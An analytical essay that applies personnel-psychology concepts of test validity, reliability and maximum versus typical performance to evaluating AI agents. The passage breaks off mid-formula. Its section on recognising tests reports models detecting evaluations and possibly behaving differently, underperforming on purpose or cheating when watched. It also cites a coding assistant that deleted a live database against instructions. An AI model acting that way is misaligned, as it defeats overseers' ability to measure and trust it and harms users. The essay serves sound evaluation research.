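Reeve and Bonaccio (2011), in *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, reviewed evidence from schools and workplaces and concluded that ability scores stay reasonably valid over time. They attribute most of the apparent decline in validity to changes in the work and in what it takes to do it well. They disagree with Hulin and colleagues less than their title suggests. An employer who uses one score to predict performance far into the future will make worse predictions even if the score is still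 accurate.

The explanation matters more for what the employer does next. Hulin and colleagues suggested testing people again at intervals. If Dahlke and colleagues are right, a new score on the same test would improve predictions only a little, and the employer would do better to work out what the job now requires and test for that. Reeve and Bonaccio make an exception for decisions about one person, for which an old score probably does become less useful. Breit sets .80 as the minimum stability for such decisions, and stability over five years is just below that at age 20, at .76.

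### Performance over a longer period

Although a test's predictions can weaken as the time between the test and the performance grows, performance can become easier to predict when an employer measures it over a longer period.

A cashier's output on any one day reflects both her usual level and that day's luck, such as a broken scanner or a coach party at noon. Suppose differences between cashiers in usual level make up 30 percent of the variance in one day's output, and luck makes up the other 70 percent. The reliability of a one-day measure is then .30. If the supermarket averages ten days, the variance due to usual level stays at .30, but the variance due to luck shrinks to a tenth, from .70 to .07. The reliability of the average is .30/.37, or .81.

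The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for an average of any number of days, k, when one day has a reliability of ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test correlates .40 with cashiers' usual levels of output, measured without error. Its correlation with their recorded output is .40 times the square root of the output measure's reliability. This gives .40 × √.30, or .22, for one day of output and .40 × √.81, or .36, for ten days.

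| Days averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .22 |
| 2 | .46 | .27 |
| 5 | .68 | .33 |
| 10 | .81 | .36 |
| 20 | .90 | .38 |
| 60 | .96 | .39 |

Most of the improvement comes in about the first two weeks, and no amount of averaging can raise the correlation above .40. The correlation rises because averaging gives the supermarket a less noisy record of the work, not because the test has become better at measuring ability.

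*Workers' whole day workload and next day cognitive performance* shows that workers' scores on short cognitive tests, averaged over 14 days, distinguished between workers with reliabilities of .90 to .96. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a 14-day average can reach a reliability of .90 even if a single day's scores have a reliability of only about .39.

The same tests were worse at tracking how each worker changed from day to day. They measured daily changes in sustained attention with a reliability of only .26, even with six tests a day. A manager could therefore learn from two weeks of scores who usually concentrates best, but couldn't safely use one day's scores to decide who needs a rest. Average attention scores also fell over the study, apparently because people began to respond more impulsively, and a two-week average would hide that decline.

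A test can predict a whole period better than any single day in it, even while its validity for single days is falling. Divide the test's average correlation with the separate days by the standard deviation of the days' average, after putting every day on the same scale:

correlation with the average = v / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

Suppose an employer measures output one day a week for ten weeks, and a test's correlation with each day's output falls evenly from .22 to .14, averaging .18. If output on one day correlates .25 on average with output on another, the test correlates .18/√(.25 + .75/10), or .32, with total output over the ten days. That is well above .22, its highest correlation with any single day.

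A longer record of someone's performance gives effort more time to vary, but it also contains less noise. This may be one more reason why Beus and Whitman found no clear effect of time in their studies of maximum and typical performance.

Averaging helps only if the errors on different days are at least partly independent. A cashier who always works the quiet morning shift has the same luck every day. Suppose a fifth of the variance due to luck in the first example comes from conditions like this that last the whole period. Averaging ten days then gives a correlation of .31 instead of .36, and no number of days would raise it above .33. A researcher who judges reliability by how well the days agree will also mistake the effect of the shift for a lasting difference between cashiers.

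The outcome must also be an average or a total, so that good days can offset bad ones. A cashier who has a bad Monday can still have a good month. But if a bookkeeper enters the wrong opening balance on the first day of preparing a company's accounts, the accounts may stay wrong however carefully she works for the next nine days, because errors compound within a task. The employer would have to average over many sets of accounts for her good work to offset such mistakes.

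## Whether AI agents have a maximum and a typical performance

A cashier who isn't being timed slows down because she is bored or would rather chat. AI agents also do worse in use than their tests suggest, although they have no such reason to slow down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that had been judged capable in internal assessments but deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

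Whether this gap resembles the cashier's depends on whether agents have a counterpart to each of the three conditions of maximum performance. Under those conditions, a worker knows that someone is evaluating the work, has to keep up full effort for only a short time, and accepts an instruction to do their best.

### Recognising a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use. They asked up to five questions about where each record came from, such as whether someone would use the answer or an evaluator would score it. A model's score for a record was the share of its replies that pointed to an evaluation.

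Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen evaluation than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would produce .50. The 12 models ranged from .76 to .89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't distinguish the two when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Their records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic any one company receives.

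How often models say unprompted that they are being tested varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found far fewer such remarks in six openly downloadable models. When the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

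However, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern in the numbers each model computes internally as it reads a prompt. This pattern separated test questions from users' requests with an AUROC above .70 at the best layer of every model. Choosing the best layer inflates this figure, and the pattern may partly reflect exam-like wording. The pattern also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had found a similar internal distinction and warned that benchmark results might not predict how models behave in use.

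A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation when it compares how often Beam mentions being tested during its developers' evaluations and in live traffic.

It is less certain that recognising a test changes what models do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed the internal signal. Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four models towards the pattern for tests, and the answers of at least three then showed more signs of recognising an evaluation. This doesn't show that the models did their tasks any differently. Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results couldn't be trusted.

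A model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test isn't necessarily trying harder. According to Li and colleagues, it might behave better than usual, deliberately underperform, cheat, or behave badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Its test score could therefore overstate or understate its ordinary performance.

Testers also find it hard to create the unobserved condition for AI agents. Klehe and Anderson's experimenter could leave the room. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose standing instructions presented the setting as real use still flagged it as an evaluation 15 to 55 percent of the time. They did so more often when the text was written in the style of AI researchers.

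One possible way to make a test look more realistic is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply, and have the model under test write a new one. But the style of the model that wrote the original replies affects how much the conversation looks like a test, and Li and colleagues found that this effect remained even after they replaced several replies.

### Stopping too early or too late

A short test helps people keep up full effort, but for an agent a short period can cut off work that was going well.

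Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, built 200 long tasks from people's real browsing and had agents carry them out on live websites. In one task, the agent has to find ten knee surgeons in New York whose own profile pages confirm that they do certain operations. It also has to enter the surgeons in a spreadsheet, leave every profile open in a tab, and summarise which hospitals appear most often. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement on that task's checklist, which averages about six items.

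Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 44.5 percent of the tasks when it could take up to 100 steps, where a step is one look at the screen and the action that follows. When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit to 200 steps, it succeeded on 76.5 percent. It had run out of steps on 39 percent of tasks under the lower limit, so the gain of 32 percentage points suggests that most of those runs would have succeeded with more steps. Jang and colleagues estimate that removing the limit would raise its success rate to 86 percent at most.

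Extra steps help only if the agent is capable enough to use them. Qwen 3.5-9B, a much weaker model, solved one of 76 hard tasks in its first 100 steps and no more in the next 100.

The lower limit therefore tested how efficiently Opus worked as well as what it could do. Klehe and Anderson similarly warned that five minutes would be too short for complex puzzles. A hundred steps took Opus about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50, so a company might well set a lower limit to save money. It would then get the lower success rate in daily use, even though the agent could do better with more steps.

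Some failures look more like poor judgement or a lack of persistence. In 12 of its runs with the lower limit, Opus met none of the requirements, and in 6 of those it kept gathering information and never produced the document the task required. This was still its most common kind of failure when the limit was 200 steps. In one run, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for a birthday weekend and reached the limit without writing the trip plan.

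By contrast, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, stopped too early in 4 of the 7 runs in which it met no requirement. It wrote a long, sensible plan, then ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

An employee who planned the work and then left without doing it would seem unmotivated. When GPT-5.4 stopped early, the cause could have been its training or the software that connected it to the browser, and four runs are too few to establish a consistent pattern. A higher step limit wouldn't help an agent that stops before reaching the limit. Running the same tasks with different software would show whether the early stopping comes from the model.

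### Getting the best out of an agent

With an agent, much of what we would call effort in a person depends on the tester's choice of wording, computing time and number of attempts.

An agent's performance depends partly on how a request is worded. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the requests they gave to agents, and also made some of the agents' tools fail. Most agents coped well with the faulty tools, but many did noticeably worse on the rephrased requests. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen for one model could understate another model's ability to recognise tests by up to .08 in AUROC. When a tester tries many prompts and reports the best result, that result is closer to maximum performance than what a customer will get from the first wording they think of.

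Many models also have a reasoning budget, which limits how much text they produce to work through a problem before they act. Jang and colleagues used the highest setting available for each model. A company that handles thousands of requests a day might choose a lower one to save time and money, and get worse results than the published score suggests. The company can close that gap by raising the budget, but a supermarket manager can't directly set how hard a cashier works.

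A model may also hold back despite the tester's efforts, as a benefit claimant might. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a check that neuropsychologists use for this, a memory test in which every question has two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, and a score far below half is unlikely unless they know the answers. Guessing would produce 35 or fewer correct answers out of 100 only about twice in a thousand tests. The same check could work for a model, but it would miss one that held back only a little.

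### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

Testers can also run an agent several times and count the best attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for k attempts:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all succeed = p^k

Researchers call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed pass^k. If each attempt independently has a 70 percent chance of success, pass@8 is more than 99.9 percent and pass^8 is about 6 percent.

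The higher figure resembles maximum performance, but it is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run eight versions of a program through automatic checks and keep one that passes. An airline whose agent decides refunds can't offer a customer the best of eight decisions. It needs the agent to apply the same policy every time.

Typical performance is an average, so its closest counterpart is the success rate of single attempts under ordinary conditions, which is 70 percent here. Success on all eight attempts is a stricter standard than typical performance.

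The two formulas can also be badly wrong if attempts don't fail independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. One simple reason failures repeat is that some tasks are harder for a model than others. The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed in 70 percent of all attempts.

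| Success rate on different tasks | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | more than 99.9% | 6% |
| 95% on half of the tasks, 45% on the other half | 99.6% | 33% |
| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |

A buyer would probably prefer the last agent, because the buyer can learn which tasks not to give it. But if the buyer can easily check results and run the agent again, the first agent will complete nearly every task.

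A related contrast appears in the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2026). They record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

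METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. (METR has since revised its tasks and method, so the exact times have changed.) The fitted curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons imply a b of about .58 and a success rate of about 71 percent on tasks that take a person an hour. Someone who needs the agent to succeed four times in five should therefore give it much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon might suggest.

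But the difference between the two horizons doesn't show how much the model's results vary on any one task. An 80 percent success rate on half-hour tasks could mean that the model always solves 80 percent of them and never solves the rest, or that it solves each one 80 percent of the time. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these two cases.

### Whether agent reliability is separate from accuracy

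Rabanser and colleagues ran such repetitions on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. Every model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Further runs tested how rephrased requests, faulty tools and changed data formats affected performance.

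Twelve metrics measure how consistent the agents were across runs, how well they coped with changed conditions, how accurately they judged their own chances of success, and how much harm their mistakes could do. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, the fourth, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA.

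Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, clearly depends on it. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

This measure of consistency is .64 at a success rate of either 10 or 90 percent, and zero at 50 percent. If an agent improves from 10 to 50 percent, its consistency score therefore falls to zero.

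The published figure averages this over all tasks. If a is the agent's overall accuracy, the average works out as

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × variance of the success rates across tasks

The variance can't be negative, so accuracy sets a minimum score. An agent with 90 percent accuracy can't score below .64, whereas one with 70 percent accuracy can score as low as .16. The three agents in the table, all with 70 percent accuracy, score .16, .41 and 1.00. So the measure distinguishes between equally accurate agents, but it also changes when only their accuracy changes.

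The formula for outcome consistency scales variance by .25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy, although an appendix to the article describes the scaling factor as the largest variance possible at a given accuracy. Scaling by that value, a(1 − a) for accuracy a, would remove the minimum score that accuracy sets, and the three agents would score 0, .30 and 1.00.

The measure of how well agents judge their own chances has a similar weakness. It is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent succeeds on a fraction a of tasks and always states a as its confidence, it scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is .75 at 50 percent accuracy and .91 at 90 percent. The agent looks more predictable at 90 percent, although it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail.

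Part of the lag behind accuracy could therefore come from the formulas. If an agent improves from a 20 to a 60 percent success rate on every task, its outcome consistency falls from .36 to .04. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But a small model that fails the same tasks every time also gets a high consistency score. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

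Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability alone makes an agent reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect, which current agents haven't achieved on realistic tasks. The table supports this, since agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they succeed eight times in a row. Agent reliability is worth measuring on its own, even though the published metrics don't fully separate it from accuracy.

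### How far the comparison with people goes

AI agents have something like a maximum and a typical performance, in that they do better under some conditions than others. Testers often choose the favourable conditions. With a generous step limit, a large reasoning budget and a carefully chosen prompt, an agent can finish tasks that it would fail under a company's ordinary settings.

Schulz and Scheuber also draw a distinction close to Cronbach's. They define an ability as what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition as what it does when its abilities are intact. They cite experiments in which researchers intervened inside a model and changed its choices without changing its skills. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) go further. They argue that agents have stable dispositions, such as how easily a user can sway them, and that psychologists'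 methods could measure these. Both work at an AI company, and their proposal needs evidence that such dispositions stay much the same across different kinds of task.

The difference between maximum and typical performance is in one respect easier to study in agents than in people because, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, researchers can copy a model exactly. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, tiredness and practice could have affected the results. With an agent, researchers can give one fresh copy a task under test conditions and another the same task under ordinary conditions, and neither copy will have practiced it. Because copies don't always act alike, researchers would need to run each condition many times.

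The comparison between people and AI agents is weakest on effort. Some people usually work close to their best and others don't, but nobody has established that models differ in a lasting trait of this kind. The operator chooses the reasoning budget, and the step limit is also external to the agent, so neither is a trait of the model.

GPT-5.4's early stopping and Opus's endless research are the most promising candidates for such a trait. To test this, researchers could rank models by how often they stop too early on one set of tasks, then see whether the ranking holds with other tasks, prompts and software. They would also have to compare models of similar ability, since an agent might stop because it can't work out what to do next.

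Repeated runs of one model can't replace a sample of people either. A thousand runs of Opus are more like a thousand days of one cashier's work than one day's work by a thousand cashiers. They can show how much Opus's performance varies and how much it drops under ordinary conditions, but not whether the models that do best in tests also do best in use. Finding that out requires a correlation across models, like the .42 between maximum and typical performance that Beus and Whitman estimated across people.

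With only 15 models, such a correlation would be very imprecise. If the true value were .42, its standard error would be about .22, and 95% of studies this size would find a correlation between roughly zero and .85. Even this range is optimistic, because the formula assumes the 15 models are unrelated, and models from the same company probably share much of their training.

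## Whether short tests predict how models score on agent benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of them costs about $600, while running it on a typical question from a short benchmark costs about one cent. If scores on a hundred such questions could predict the SWE-bench Verified result, a developer could check every version of a model during training instead of waiting for the finished one.

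Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) make a strong case in *PACE* that short tests can predict how models score on agent benchmarks. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several openly downloadable ones. Their predictors came from 19 short benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, competition mathematics, following instructions and solving visual puzzles. They used these to predict average scores on four agent benchmarks. The first two were SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, the set of tasks for a general assistant that Rabanser and colleagues also used. The third, SWE-bench Multimodal, has bug reports that include screenshots and other images. In the fourth, SWT-bench, the agent writes a test that fails while a bug is present and passes once it is fixed. All the agents ran on the same software, so differences in their scores should come mainly from the models.

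### How PACE chooses its items

The short benchmarks supply 44,238 items, and PACE picks 100 of them for each agent benchmark. It starts by measuring how closely the models' order on each item matches their order on the agent benchmark. This is a rank correlation, which works like an ordinary correlation but uses only the order of the scores. Some items get in on the strength of that correlation alone. For the rest, PACE multiplies the correlation by a measure of how much the item contributes to the main differences between models across the whole pool. For each of these two groups, a regression then turns a model's scores on the items into a forecast:

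predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the model's score on the first item and w₁ is the weight the regression gives it. With so many weights and so few models, countless combinations would fit the data perfectly, so the regression also penalises large weights. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two groups' predictions.

Personnel psychologists score biodata in much the same way. They don't have to explain why an answer predicts performance, but they must check that it still does in new people, since some answers will have matched performance by chance.

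Chance correlations are a much bigger danger with 14 models and 44,238 items. Even if no item were really related to the agent benchmark, more than 300 would correlate with it at .70 or stronger, positively or negatively, across 13 models.

Song and colleagues held out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the items and fit the regression, and then predicted the held-out model's score. They were right to repeat the selection each time, because a model whose results had been used to choose the items would look easier to predict than a new one. It is less clear how they tuned settings such as the balance between the two groups of items. If they tuned them on the same held-out scores, the published errors are a little too small.

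Their comparison with Lasso, a standard regression that drops most items by setting their weights to zero, shows that a good fit can be misleading. Lasso's predictions had an average rank correlation of .99 with the agent scores when it was fitted to all 14 models, but .46 for models it hadn't been fitted to.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The table gives PACE's results for the held-out models.

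| Agent benchmark | Average error, in percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | .79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | .67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | .89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | .89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | .81 | 84% |

By comparison, a cognitive test with a validity of .31 would put about 60 percent of pairs of employees in the right order. PACE's predictions were almost as accurate with only 25 items. Their average error was 4.0 points, and they also put 84 percent of pairs in the right order.

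An error of 3.8 points is impressive only if the models' scores differ by much more than that. Song and colleagues don't compare PACE with guessing the average score for every model, but one of their Lasso results probably approximates that guess. At the strictest setting, Lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of zero with the real scores and an average error of 7.5 points. Lasso had most likely dropped every item and predicted nearly the same score for each model. If so, PACE's error is roughly half of what guessing the average would give.

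The improvement is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the average error was 2.1 points for PACE and 2.8 for the best version of Lasso. Lasso's error was small even though it ranked the models only slightly better than chance, with a rank correlation of .15, because the models scored so close together that almost any forecast near the average would have had a small error.

Agent scores also depend partly on luck, because a benchmark with a few hundred tasks might happen to suit one model. To allow for this, PACE fits the regression to many versions of each agent score, each calculated from a random redraw of the benchmark's tasks. Without this step, the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified drops from .67 to .39. A result that depends this much on one step may not hold for other models.

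Fourteen models are too few to settle the matter. Even if they were unrelated to one another, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of .79 for GAIA would run from about .45 to .93, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified from about .2 to .9. PACE's advantage over ridge regression, another standard method, could therefore easily be luck. PACE had an average rank correlation of .81, compared with .76 for ridge, but ridge ordered more pairs correctly on GAIA. Song and colleagues also leave out the simplest baseline, a model's plain average over the 19 short benchmarks, which would make selecting items unnecessary if it worked about as well.

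The chosen items often don't resemble the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, but 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict it come from two benchmarks, one of visual puzzles and one about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models sharply, whereas most of the models can already do the short coding exercises. In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, such items are signs rather than samples, and PACE picked them without any theory of what an agent needs.

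The forecasts could therefore become less accurate if companies change how they train models. A company whose model handles images well may now also have trained it well for coding. If a new developer worked hard on images and neglected code, PACE might predict far too high a score. A developer could also train a model on the published items, which would raise the forecast without improving the agent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts may fail for models unlike the original 14 and that developers could game the items, and they suggest updating both the items and the set of models periodically.

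None of the four benchmarks represents a long run well. Song and colleagues report prices instead of durations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost per task ranged from $0.38 on GAIA to $1.89 on SWE-bench Multimodal. Jang and colleagues paid about $2.50 for half an hour of browsing by Claude Opus 4.6. The two models have different prices, so the comparison is rough, but the tasks in PACE probably take an agent minutes rather than days.

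PACE also forecasts only an average score. Two models with a predicted score of 70 percent might fail on different tasks, so a buyer could not use the forecast to decide which tasks to keep away from each model.

A buyer comparing two or three models may be able to afford to run a sample of agent tasks directly. A hundred randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified would cost about $120 per model. PACE gives equally good forecasts for roughly a hundredth of the price of sampling agent tasks, but the saving matters most to a developer testing hundreds of versions. Someone also has to run the full agent benchmarks on a dozen or more models before PACE can choose any items.

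### General benchmarks that predicted almost nothing

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *APTBench*. They collected published scores on general and agent benchmarks for 12 language models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The general benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench, in which an agent types commands to a computer; and two sets of simulated customer service tasks.

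The correlations between general and agent benchmarks were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K and two other models scored above 92, but all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

Chance could explain part of the contrast with PACE. If the true correlation were .50, samples of 12 unrelated models would usually give correlations between −.10 and .83. If it were .80, they would rarely give one below .42. Chance could therefore hide a moderate relationship, but is unlikely to hide one as strong as PACE appears to have found. The many negative correlations add less evidence than they seem to, because they all come from the same few models.

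A more important difference is that Qin and colleagues took the two sets of scores from different versions of each model. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. Qin and colleagues used general scores from the base models and agent scores from the finished ones. This is a bit like testing school leavers and then rating them at work after each has gone through a different apprenticeship. If one company puts much more effort into the later training, its agent may be far better than another company's even if their base models score equally well on general tests. Song and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the finished models, so differences in later training could affect both sets of scores.

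The choice of models may also have pushed the correlations down. A model that does badly on every kind of test attracts little attention, so well-known models tend to be good at something. If knowledge and agent skills were unrelated across all models, they would still correlate negatively among the models good enough at one or the other to become well known, because a model with modest knowledge would be in that group only if it had strong agent skills.

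### Models with similar scores

Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores Qin and colleagues collected were between 80 and 90, while the SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from around 20 to over 60. The MMLU and GSM8K scores came from the developers' own reports, and developers run these tests in slightly different ways. A gap of one or two points may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability, and many of the models differed by no more than that.

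Personnel psychologists call this range restriction. Suppose a short test correlates .90 with agent scores across all models, from small old ones to the best available. A buyer will seriously consider only a few strong models, whose test scores are much closer together. The table shows the correlation that the range restriction formula predicts among those models, and the chance that the test puts two of them in the right order.

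| Spread of test scores, compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | .90 | 86% |
| Half | .72 | 76% |
| One third | .57 | 69% |
| One fifth | .38 | 62% |

The forecasts are no less accurate in points than before, but when models differ by only a few points, an error that size can change their order. This is probably why PACE had both its smallest average error and its lowest rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified. It also means that a correlation from a wide mix of models will overstate how useful a test is for choosing among the leading models.

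PACE may partly overcome the problem by selecting items on which the models differ. A question that every leading model answers correctly can't help rank them, and an average over all of MMLU includes a great many such questions. Neither study shows how much this selection helps, but Song and colleagues could find out from their existing data by correlating each short benchmark's overall average with the 14 models' agent scores. If the overall averages predict nearly as well as the chosen items, item selection can't be the main reason the two studies disagree. The use of base models seems the most likely main cause, with the narrow range of scores adding to the disagreement, though I have little confidence in this.

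Qin and colleagues also built their own test for base models, which comes closer to a work sample. They turned records of people and agents completing real tasks into nearly 6,000 short questions. In some questions, the model gets the first few steps of a successful attempt and picks the best next step from several options. In others, it writes the next command. The base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

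This agrees with the finding from personnel selection that tests of job knowledge predict performance better when they match the job. However, the comparison with MMLU isn't quite fair. The new analysis left out at least four of the 12 models because their base versions weren't public. One was Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower scores. Leaving it out might have improved MMLU's correlations too, so both tests should be compared on the same models.

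The correlation with SWE-bench Verified grew stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the questions with the longest texts, although those most resemble the middle of a long run. They suggest that some base models handle long texts poorly. GLM-4.5 also got none of the questions right when it had to write the next command for fixing a bug. This looks like a technical failure, because a smaller version of the same model got 27 percent. With so few models, one such score can change a correlation a great deal.

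### Cognitive tests for models

The items in these two studies are mostly exam questions, coding exercises and pieces of an agent's work. Other researchers have given models the tests that psychologists use to measure reasoning, memory and attention in people.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three cognitive tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In the spatial working memory test, it searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box that can't contain one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it sorts cards by a rule it must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

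Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated .86 with the average score on 11 other benchmarks. With so few models, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about .50 to .97. Even .50 would be a respectable validity for an employment test, but the correlation here is with scores on other tests, not with success on long runs. Some of the 11 may be agent benchmarks, but the average combines them with the rest.

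A high correlation between a short test and an agent benchmark isn't surprising, because most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. When Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor, similar to general cognitive ability in people, accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Among models that range from weak to strong, almost any reasonable test will measure this factor to some extent and so will appear to predict scores on the others. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that tests of memory or flexible thinking predict anything that an ordinary exam doesn't.

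Results for the separate tests were less consistent. The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated .87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but across only six models and with an interval from about .2 to .99. The same test correlated just .09 with the average of the general benchmarks. A text version of the spatial working memory test correlated .43 with a task in which models read a long passage one word at a time and then answered a question. Of these results, this comes closest to a memory test predicting work over a long text, but its interval, from about −.3 to .8, includes zero.

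The spatial working memory test hardly tests a model's memory, because the model can see all its previous moves. When Haznitrama and colleagues showed 11 people the same record, their average score rose from .90 to .98, so the difficult part for people had been remembering. Several of the models still scored near zero on the hard picture version, so their difficulty was in using information they could already see. An agent on a long run often has to do this too, for instance when it checks a record of what it has already tried. The test could plausibly predict success at this, but its correlation with other benchmarks doesn't establish that.

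The scores can also be unstable. On one picture version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of .38, so the score from a single run would be a very unreliable predictor.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models, 54 in all, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including repeating lists of digits, ignoring distracting information and judging one's own confidence. The study mainly compared the models' errors with those of people. It also tested whether a model's scores on some tasks could predict its scores on others, but it didn't measure any outside outcome, such as success at agent tasks, so it can't show whether the tasks can forecast one.

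It does give reason to doubt that the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people. Two of the tasks are supposed to draw on working memory. In one, the model repeats digits forwards or backwards, and in the other it says whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier. Scores on the two tasks correlated .32 among people but only .08 among models. Hou and colleagues then predicted each task score for model families they had left out. Knowing the scores on tasks from the same psychological group reduced the error by 3 percent, which could be chance, since about 15 percent of random groupings of the tasks did at least as well.

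The main dimension along which the models' scores differed correlated .80 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). If success on agent tasks also correlated .80 with size, cognitive scores and agent success would correlate .64 (.80 × .80) even if they had nothing else in common. A buyer who knew a model's size would then learn little more from the test. Researchers could compare models of similar size to find out whether the test adds anything, but those models would also have more similar scores, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

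No published study seems to relate tests of memory or attention to agents' success on long runs. Such a study would need about 47 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40, and most of these researchers had fewer. Hou and colleagues had 54, but these came from only 23 families, and the smallest would probably fail every long task, whatever they scored on the cognitive tests.

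## Whether success on short stages adds up to success on a long run

A correlation across models can help a buyer pick the better agent for long tasks, but it doesn't show how often that agent will finish a particular job. A tester could forecast that rate by dividing the job into stages, measuring the agent's success on each one and combining the results.

In the simplest version, a run has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. The steps succeed or fail independently, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Then

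chance that the whole run succeeds = p^n

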